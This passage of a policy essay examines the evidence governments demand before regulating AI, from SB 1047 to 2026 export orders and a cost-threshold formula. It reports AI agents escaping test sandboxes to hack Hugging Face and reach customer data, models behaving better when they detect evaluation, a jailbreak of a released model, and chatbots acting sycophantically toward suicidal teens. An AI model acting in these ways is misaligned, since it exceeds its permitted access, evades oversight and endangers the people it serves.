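Five days before the veto, seventeen researchers published a more moderate proposal, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk should meet a high standard. They feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good.

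This is close to Hill's view that the evidence needed should depend on how burdensome the decision will be. The principle is sound, but Bommasani and colleagues defined neither "highly committal" nor "high". Someone who thought SB 1047 would end open-source AI could therefore cite them against the bill, while someone who thought it only required a safety plan could say their standard did not apply.

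They also set four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a blueprint matching policies to conditions that might arise. The blueprint is the most useful of these, because people who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more likely could still agree on what to do if it does.

Casper and colleagues call the milestones "unworkably vague". They point out that a large public database of AI risks already existed, and that it is hard to see what more the first milestone would require. If nobody can tell when researchers have reached a milestone, an opponent of regulation can always say that they haven't. Casper and colleagues also found that five of the seventeen had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including a vice president at Meta, and that the article had not disclosed these ties.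 A later note acknowledged unlisted affiliations without naming them. Readers should have known about the ties, but this doesn't make the principle wrong.

The two camps have since moved closer together. Bommasani and most of his co-authors later recommended that governments protect outside researchers who test AI models in good faith and require large AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

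### What the existing evidence leaves out

Casper and colleagues argue that waiting for evidence is a problem because companies and researchers collect it unevenly, and companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft corrected the behaviour but never published a report on its cause, so other developers could not learn from the mistake.

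Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can check whether a model insults an ethnic group and train it to stop. Subtler prejudice in the words the model associates with that group is harder to detect and can remain after the insults stop. A government that acts only on measured harm will tend to deal with the insults and overlook the subtler prejudice.

A good safety record can also be misleading. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. If each flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, there would still have been a 39 per cent chance of nine safe flights in a row. Several years without an AI catastrophe therefore offer reassurance about common dangers, but much less about rare ones, and even less about models that nobody has built yet.

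Casper and colleagues mostly assume that these biases hide harm. They note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. But bias can also exaggerate harm. Donors who already worry about catastrophic risk fund some of the research on it, and a company may benefit when people think its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Gaps in the evidence are a reason to collect more, but they don't indicate what the new evidence will show.

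### Do process rules really cost little?

To fill the gaps, Casper and colleagues list 15 objectives for governments, nearly all of them process rules. They regard the costs as light, and describe the downside of registering large models as "practically negligible" compared with the risks. Four of their objectives show how much the costs vary:

| Objective | What it could reveal | Main cost to the developer |
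|---|---|---|
| Register frontier models | Who is building which models | A form |
| Report serious incidents | How often models fail, and how | Staff time and bad publicity |
| Have outsiders assess the risks | Dangers the developer missed or hid | Fees, access to secret systems, perhaps delay |
| Let courts compare safety documents | Whether a firm was less careful than its rivals | More exposure to lawsuits |

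Registration and incident reporting cost little. Outside assessment may be cheap too, if the company doesn't have to wait for the result before releasing the model. For a model that cost $100 million to train, $2 million of testing adds 2 per cent. But if the model would bring in $5 million a day, a 60-day wait for the assessors would delay $300 million of revenue. Casper and colleagues ask for an assessment and a report, but they don't say that release must wait for them, as it would have to under a licence.

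They answer the complaint about burden by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to meet the most expensive requirements, such as risk assessments. As in the CFTC's dispute over trading firms, this reduces both the cost and the benefit of a rule, unless the companies would otherwise break their promises. Smaller developers that have made no such promises would pay more, which is a reason to apply the rules only to developers above some size.

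The proposal on court documents is meant to change how companies behave. Lawyers often advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent may use the document at trial. If every developer had to keep such records, and courts could compare them, a careless company would stand out. This could make AI safer, but it would work through the threat of damages, so companies might have to pay for those as well as for the paperwork.

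Opponents also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work. This is a good answer to anyone who says more evidence must come first, but it is less convincing to someone who expects officials to overreact to it, as the US government arguably did with swine flu in 1976.

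### Evidence about harm that has not happened

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to advise California on AI, including Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the call for a high evidentiary standard. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a much broader view of evidence than "little scientific evidence of harm" implies. It includes observed harm, computer models and simulations, "adversarial testing" (in which experts try to make an AI model do something dangerous), and comparisons with earlier technologies.

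The *California Report* points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. This shows that a prediction can be good evidence, but predictions about AI have weaker support. Physicists could calculate the energy of a nuclear explosion from a well-tested theory, whereas no such theory predicts what an AI model will do. The report itself calls current ways of evaluating models "nascent and ad hoc".

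The historical comparisons have a weakness too, because none of them was a false alarm. They include tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet, along with successes such as seat belts and building codes, so they can show how a government misses a harm but not how it overreacts.

Tests of AI models produced stronger evidence. Bommasani and colleagues report that, in the months after the veto, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on one test, and that OpenAI wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic took on the burden of proof by treating uncertainty about danger as a reason for precautions.

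These results make it hard to defend the claim that the danger is "entirely theoretical". They do not show that attacks will follow, because a person who knows what to do must also obtain materials and carry out difficult laboratory work. But tests may also understate the danger, because some models can detect evaluation and may behave better as a result.

Bommasani and colleagues borrow the term "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, a review by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If policymakers act early on limited evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in capabilities could make it impossible to reduce the risk in time. The 2026 edition attributes the same dilemma to AI changing quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly.

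In this dilemma, governments risk either a false alarm or a missed harm, and nobody knows how long they have to decide. The dilemma is severe for a ban but mild for an incident-reporting rule, and it applies to only some of AI's risks. The Bengio review found clear evidence that AI already contributes to scams, sexual images made without consent and violations of privacy. The evidence on biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of human control was growing but incomplete, and experts' predictions ranged from serious harm within months to none for decades.

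### Who brings evidence to regulators?

One can also look at how much evidence each side offers. American agencies usually invite public comments before they make a rule. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI issued by 10 federal agencies. They removed duplicates, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664. They then used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had marked by hand.

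Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared comments of equal length. Their ratios imply these numbers for a comment of typical length:

| Commenter | Expected citations |
|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 |
| Businesses | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 |
| Universities | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About 42 per cent of research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review when the comment was submitted. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work. More than half of self-citations came from 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups.

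Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses' citation habits conflict "deeply" with their calls for evidence-based policy. This conclusion has some merit, but a count of citations doesn't measure how good the evidence is, and a company may describe its own experience without citing anything. The businesses that commented also weren't necessarily the ones that had demanded more evidence. A firm that thinks the government should prove harm has less reason to supply proof itself, so a lack of interest in research may not be the only reason it cites few sources. The study can't show whether any of the citations influenced a regulator.

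### The argument in late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published principles for federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also wants developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version of this "speed limit" internally, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause.

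He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern it. On this view, a regulator would need to know whether a particular developer has tested its model and can control it, which is easier to establish than the chance of a catastrophe. But the proposals need different amounts of evidence. Requiring a risk assessment only imposes a procedure, while an order to stop training could cost a company a great deal, so slight suspicion would not justify such an order. The waiting period falls between the two, since it gives people time to examine a model but would delay every developer, even those whose models are safe.

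David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. He means that a company is shaping rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, since a large company can afford compliance more easily than a new competitor can. It is a reason to examine who the rules would cover and what compliance would cost them, but it is not evidence about whether the danger is real. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic. The politics may soon change. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

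In September, Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' job (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). He wants product liability, rather than a system of government approval, to discipline developers, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The Cato Institute similarly argues that existing law should deal with most harms and that new rules should wait for problems it can't reach.

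Liability has the advantage that nobody has to forecast anything. The company, which knows most about its product, decides how careful to be and pays if it gets this wrong. Liability works best for harms that are limited in size and easy to trace. If a company worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, its victims could recover no more than about a tenth, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. An injured person may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Liability for catastrophic harm was also among the things that critics of SB 1047 disliked most.

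### Facts, burdens and measures

| Position | Who must prove what | Kind of evidence | Degree of certainty | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk first | The government, that AI adds danger | Comparisons with existing technology | More than hypotheticals | Any new regime for AI |
| Strong evidence for strong measures | Those who want the measure, that the risk is serious | Research, tests and monitoring | High | "Highly committal" policy |
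| Process rules now | Nobody, before the first process rules | A plausible risk is enough | Low | Registration, assessments, incident reports |
| Speed limit | Developers, that they have examined the risks | Risk assessments and outside tests | Not specified | Waiting periods and a power to block training |
| Liability | The injured person, that the product caused harm | Harm that has already happened | Usually more likely than not | Damages |

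Much of the dispute over SB 1047 was about what the bill would require. Lofgren opposed the bill, citing a lack of evidence, but supported its protections for whistleblowers, employees who report dangers at their own companies. Casper and colleagues also support these protections, as does the *California Report*. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can therefore support the same low-burden rule on the same evidence.

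Casado disagrees with Casper and colleagues mainly about the burden of proof. Both accept that nobody has measured AI's marginal risk well. He concludes that governments should keep to existing law until someone does, while they conclude that governments should make companies help measure it. More research would not settle this, because they disagree about what governments should do before the research is finished.

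Sacks and Amodei disagree about the facts as well. A 90-day wait is a long delay for little benefit if concern about AI safety is mostly panic, but it may be too short if a model could soon help build a successor that its developers can't control. Better tests could narrow this disagreement, provided people outside the companies can run them.

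## Is the bar for AI in practice higher or lower than in the earlier cases?

Lawmakers sometimes accept different evidence when they vote than they demand in debate. For AI, the evidence they have accepted varies widely by harm. Only two members of the US House of Representatives voted against a ban on publishing sexual deepfakes. Yet lawmakers in Colorado and the European Union have repeatedly postponed rules on discrimination by algorithms, a harm that researchers have measured unusually well.

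### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. In December 2017 the news site Motherboard reported that a Reddit user was putting actresses' faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 the company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96 per cent of them pornographic. Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, was 14 when a classmate used AI to turn her ordinary photographs into nudes and shared them. Her family spent months trying to get the images removed from Snapchat.

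Congress passed the Take It Down Act in April 2025, and President Trump signed it in May. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

Publishing these images is itself the injury, so nobody had to show that they lead to later harm. The ban also does the public very little harm. The removal duty was more controversial. A platform has two days to act on a signed request from someone who believes in good faith that the image was published without consent, and critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expect platforms to delete lawful pictures rather than investigate. Congress accepted the risk of wrongful removals to get real cases removed quickly. The act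 covers people who publish the images and platforms that host them, but not companies that make the software used to create them.

### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots simulate a friend or partner. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot from the company Character.AI, and his mother sued that October. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide after finding his long conversations with ChatGPT.

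These are case reports, but they are unusually detailed because the families have transcripts of the conversations. A transcript can show that a chatbot responded dangerously to a suicidal child, but not whether the child would otherwise have lived. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. Any product this popular will have many suicidal users, so the figure shows how often ChatGPT's safeguards matter but not whether ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal.

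Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 that same month. Since January 2026, companies have had to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. They must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break at least every three hours. The day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He feared that it could amount to a complete ban for minors. He therefore accepted the same evidence as enough for reminders and procedures, but not for a restriction on the product.

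Other claims are going through the courts. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises seven suits alleging that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic". Florida sued the company in June 2026 for concealing serious risks (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*) and wants up to $10,000 for each violation (PPC Land, 2026). Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Setzer's mother and other families, so no jury will decide whether its chatbot caused his death.

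### Discrimination

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers measured the harm, found its mechanism and showed how to reduce it; no one has done all three for chatbots and suicide.

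Colorado passed the first broad American law on such systems in May 2024. It required developers, and companies using AI for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. Legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026, then repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new act is narrower and due to take effect on 1 January 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). It focuses more on AI systems' outcomes and less on the technology, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026).

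Even the January date is in dispute. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement is suspended because the AI company xAI sued over the earlier act, but the state's draft rules from October keep the date. The US Chamber of Commerce wants at least another twelve months. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the state has published no figures on what compliance will cost, which is a request for evidence about the rules rather than the harm.

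The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the burden on the seller. Before selling an AI system for a "high-risk" use, such as hiring or lending, a company must assess its risks, check its data, provide for human oversight and certify that it complies. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for most such uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, mainly because the technical standards companies need were not ready.

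Most of these are process rules, which should need less evidence than bans, and the evidence of harm was good. The rules probably ran into trouble because they cover so many firms. Any bank, employer or landlord that uses AI for important decisions might have to follow them, including small firms with no staff to handle compliance.

### Catastrophic misuse and loss of control

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so the evidence that one could consists of tests, models and forecasts. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 candidates, including known nerve agents. The team made none of the molecules, so the experiment did not show that the program would help an attacker produce a weapon.

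The first binding rule on frontier models came less than two years later. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023, and by January 2024 the Commerce Department was using it to make developers report safety test results. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In August 2025 the EU began requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026.

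Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers. SB 1047 would have forbidden the release of a dangerous model, but SB 53 does not.

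New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the rest closer to California's law. AI Law Tracker lists it as taking effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states enacted the planning and reporting rules but not the ban. This fits the idea that limited evidence justifies starting with process rules. The rules also required little new work, because the few companies they cover already published safety plans.

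### The order of 12 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners to repair their own systems. The White House prepared an executive order on vetting such models. Trump withdrew it in May, hours before the signing ceremony, over concerns that it might slow American firms competing with China, according to Just Security. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he signed a nearly identical order on 2 June.

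The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. The public evidence for the order was largely what Anthropic and its partners had reported about Mythos.

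Ten days later the government issued a binding order. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. Researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and then prohibited it from letting any foreign national use them without permission. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone that evening.

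The government published no evidence that day. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. A day later, David Sacks gave the administration's side on social media, writing that a trusted partner had found the flaw and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. Lawrence reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

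The government lifted the order on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reported that Amazon's researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but outsiders with access to the same models could check it.

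The order led Anthropic to train a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks more harmless requests. A temporary, reversible order needs less evidence than a permanent ban, and officials may have had classified evidence of a greater danger. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the NSA was pressing for controls before Fable 5 came out. But this order withdrew a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people, and officials could probably have found out within a day whether older models did the same thing.

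The law officials used let them act without publishing evidence. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks the Commerce Department most likely relied on its power to send a company a letter that requires an export licence immediately, without the usual notice and public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and no court ruled on the question before the order ended.

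The episode also gave other companies a reason to treat voluntary requests as commands. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing without a law. In August the administration reportedly completed the framework for the June order but kept it secret. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026), which was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026). As long as it stays secret, outsiders can't tell how much evidence the government requires to hold back a model.

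### Agents that left their tests

OpenAI disclosed a different kind of evidence on 21 July. While it was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, the agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

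Other companies then reported similar failures. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project.

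These incidents are strong evidence that developers can lose control of agents during tests, since several companies independently reported this and kept records. They are much weaker evidence of a coming catastrophe, because developers had given the agents hacking tasks, sometimes with safeguards switched off, and nobody reported a death or injury.

That last point matters under SB 53. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. One definition covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if the deception clearly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Companies may therefore have had no duty to report many of these failures. A reporting rule is supposed to reveal a danger before people are hurt, so California probably set this threshold too high.

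California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The suit relies on the broad grounds of unfair business practices and public nuisance. The state will generally have to prove its case to the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. Much of the evidence was already public in reports by OpenAI and Hugging Face. The investigation added the allegation that OpenAI admitted to more than 80 incidents of lost control during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

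OpenAI replied that California was singling it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. This is a better argument for regulating the whole industry than for leaving OpenAI alone. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000, so an order to change OpenAI's practices would probably matter more. The suit could also discourage openness, because a company that publishes its failures gives prosecutors evidence. A clear legal duty to report failures would weaken the incentive to hide them, since hiding one would also be a violation.

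Congress has moved more slowly. White reports in *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers* that members were considering bills in September that ranged from safety duties for frontier developers to a pause on the most advanced development. None had become law by early December, more than four months after OpenAI's announcement. The SEC acted 35 days after the flash crash, but it already had the power to do so.

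### What each measure required

| Harm and measure | Who had to prove what | Kind of evidence | Degree of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes: publication ban and removal duty | Those who wanted the law, that people were publishing the images | Victims' accounts and the images themselves | Near certainty |
| Companion chatbots: notices, reminders and procedures | Legislators, that chatbots could endanger children | Case reports and lawsuits | A plausible risk |
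| Discrimination: assessments, notices and oversight | Legislators, that AI can discriminate, and then that the rules were workable | Measured differences between groups | High for the harm, low for the rules' costs |
| Catastrophe: safety plans and incident reports | Legislators, that a catastrophe was possible | Tests of models, forecasts, comparisons with other industries | A plausible risk |
| Hacking with Fable 5 and Mythos 5: the June order | The government, but not in public | One company's unpublished report | Not stated |
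| Escaped agents: California's suit | The state, that OpenAI misled or endangered the public | Company reports and the state's investigation | More likely than not |

California legislators needed much less evidence to require safety plans for AI than Congress did to require a label on cigarettes. The harm from smoking was already established, whereas California acted to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened. The SEC's market access rule is a closer comparison because it was also based on a plausible failure and required firms to check for it.

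It is harder to show that lasting limits on AI need more evidence than limits on other products. California and New York rejected bans on releasing dangerous models, but the evidence of catastrophic risk in 2024 and 2025 was also weaker than the evidence on leaded gasoline in 1973, so the bans could have failed under the same standard. The best comparison is between AB 1064 and Australia's age limit, since both proposed to restrict children's access to a product on disputed evidence. Australia passed its limit, while California's governor vetoed AB 1064. But American courts protect speech more strongly, and a single governor made the decision in California, so the difference may have little to do with AI.

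Legal obstacles can also block limits on AI, however strong the evidence. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little legal room to regulate open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Some evidence contradicts the idea that governments readily adopt process rules for AI but not substantive limits. The EU agreement that postponed the high-risk duties, which are mostly process rules, also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Without waiting for much evidence of harm in Europe, the EU has also banned several uses of AI since February 2025, including some forms of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour. In February 2023, more than a year before Setzer's death, Italy's data protection authority ordered the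 companion chatbot Replika to stop using Italians' data, citing risks to children. The US federal government still has no binding process rules for frontier models, even though such rules would affect only a few companies.

A measure's cost and the number of firms that must pay it explain these cases better than whether the measure regulates process or substance. Requirements for safety plans from a few rich developers and a ban on fake nudes both passed, while paperwork requirements for thousands of employers and lenders stalled. On this account, legislators treat AI much as they treat other products, except that they have accepted process rules meant to prevent catastrophe unusually early.

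National security orders are an exception, but the sample is a single order from June 2026. Earlier governments also acted quickly without full public evidence when officials saw an emergency, as with swine flu in 1976. The difference is that President Ford announced the reasons for the vaccination programme, and specialists could dispute them before it began.

### Why years are a poor measure

Adding AI to the historical comparison gives these lags. The AI rows, like most of the others, use American measures:

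| Case | First credible warning | First binding measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | September 1950 | January 1966, warning label | 15 years |
| Leaded gasoline | May 1925 | November 1973, lead limits | 48½ years |
| Algorithmic trading | February 2009 | June 2010, circuit breakers | 16 months |
| Children's social media | November 2017 | August 2023, EU risk assessments | Just under 6 years |
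| Discrimination by algorithms | May 2016, ProPublica's analysis of criminal risk scores | July 2023, New York City's bias audits for hiring software | 7 years |
| Sexual deepfakes | December 2017 | July 2019, Virginia's ban on sharing them | 19 months |
| Catastrophic misuse | March 2022 | January 2024, federal reporting of tests | 22 months |
| Companion chatbots | October 2024, the Setzer lawsuit | November 2025, New York's notices and suicide procedures | 1 year |
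| Hacking with Mythos-class models | April 2026 | June 2026, the export order | 2 months |

Most of the AI lags are short, but they make governments look more responsive than they are. Several of the measures are local or mild, and the federal reporting rule lasted only about a year. The federal ban on publishing sexual deepfakes took almost seven and a half years. The starting dates are also debatable. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might lose control of machines that learn, and counting from then would make the lag for that danger more than 60 years.

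The larger problem is that the technology changes while governments wait. Tetraethyl lead was the same chemical in 1925 and 1973, so every study in between added to knowledge of it. Urbina's warning in 2022 concerned a specialised program for chemists. Developers had to report their tests 22 months later, in January 2024, but that rule was aimed at general-purpose models like ChatGPT and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in the meantime.

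A delay of a given length can also matter far more with AI. The EU postponed most of its high-risk duties by 16 months, which is as long as the entire lag for algorithmic trading. If companies replace their models every six months, a study that takes a year will describe a model two generations out of date when it appears. Its findings may still hold for newer models, but somebody has to test that. Rules that list the abilities of today's models have the same problem. Acting fast doesn't solve it. The government withdrew Fable 5 over a jailbreak three days after the model's release, but older models could already do what the jailbreak allowed, according to Anthropic's tests.

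## How likely must a harm be before acting is worth its cost?

When the American government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not say how likely it thought a serious attack was. Officials rarely state such a probability, although restricting a product makes sense only if the harm is likely enough to justify the cost. The action threshold is the lowest probability of harm at which a measure is worth its cost, and anyone can calculate it from estimates of three other quantities.

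### The formula

Let *L* be the loss if the feared harm occurs, *C* the cost of the measure, and *e* the share of the expected loss that the measure would prevent. If the harm has probability *p*, the expected loss without the measure is *pL*. The measure prevents *epL* of this and costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. It is therefore worth its cost if *epL* is greater than *C*, which means

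*p* > *C* / (*eL*).

*C* has to include the paperwork and everything people give up because of the measure, such as the benefits of a delayed product.

Suppose an AI catastrophe would do $100 billion of damage, and a government is considering two measures against it:

| | Restriction on release | Reporting rule |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (*C*) | $2 billion | $0.05 billion |
| Share of expected loss prevented (*e*) | 0.25 | 0.05 |
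| Value if the harm is certain (*eL*) | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Action threshold | 8% | 1% |

The reporting rule prevents a fifth as much harm as the restriction but costs a fortieth as much, so it is justified at an eighth of the probability the restriction requires. This is a numerical example of Hill's idea of differential standards. The civil courts' standard of "more likely than not" would be right for the restriction only if the restriction cost $12.5 billion.

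A measure that passes its threshold is better than doing nothing, but another measure may be better still. At a probability of 9 per cent, the restriction would save $0.25 billion on average after its costs, and the reporting rule would save $0.4 billion. If the government can adopt only one, it should choose the restriction only when the probability is above 9.75 per cent.

Mistakes about *L* and *e* can change the threshold a great deal. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the restriction's threshold falls from 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent, and if it would cost $10 billion, the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If it would cost less than $8 billion, the restriction isn't worth its cost even if the harm is certain. If the loss and the restriction's effectiveness are both half of what officials assumed, the threshold is 32 per cent.

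Effectiveness (*e*) often gets the least attention of the three. Lofgren's best objection to SB 1047 was about effectiveness, and so was the main weakness in the case for Australia's age limit. More research on how dangerous a product is would not have fixed either problem.

Officials need to know only whether *p* is above or below the threshold, not its exact value. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends this kind of "breakeven analysis" when experts can give a range but not a single figure. One of his examples is a catastrophe with a probability above 1 per cent but below 5. Anywhere in that range, the reporting rule above is worth its cost and the restriction is not. If the range were 1 to 20 per cent, the reporting rule would still be worth its cost, but the restriction might or might not be.

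### Waiting for better evidence

Officials can also postpone the decision while researchers learn more. Suppose a $10 billion measure would completely prevent a $100 billion loss that has a 20 per cent chance of happening. Acting now would cost $10 billion, compared with an average loss of $20 billion from never acting.

Now suppose that a test will show after one year whether the danger is real. A government that waits for the result pays for the measure only if it is needed, but during the year some share *d* of the harm becomes impossible to prevent. In billions of dollars, waiting costs on average

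0.2 × (10 + 100*d*) = 2 + 20*d*.

The expected cost of waiting is less than 10, the cost of acting at once, if *d*, the share of the harm that becomes unavoidable during the wait, is below 0.4. Waiting is therefore the better choice even if a third of the harm becomes unavoidable, because a government that acted at once would waste its money four times out of five.

The case for waiting is much weaker if the test is unreliable. If it misses 30 per cent of real harms, the government takes no action in those cases and suffers the whole loss. The average cost becomes

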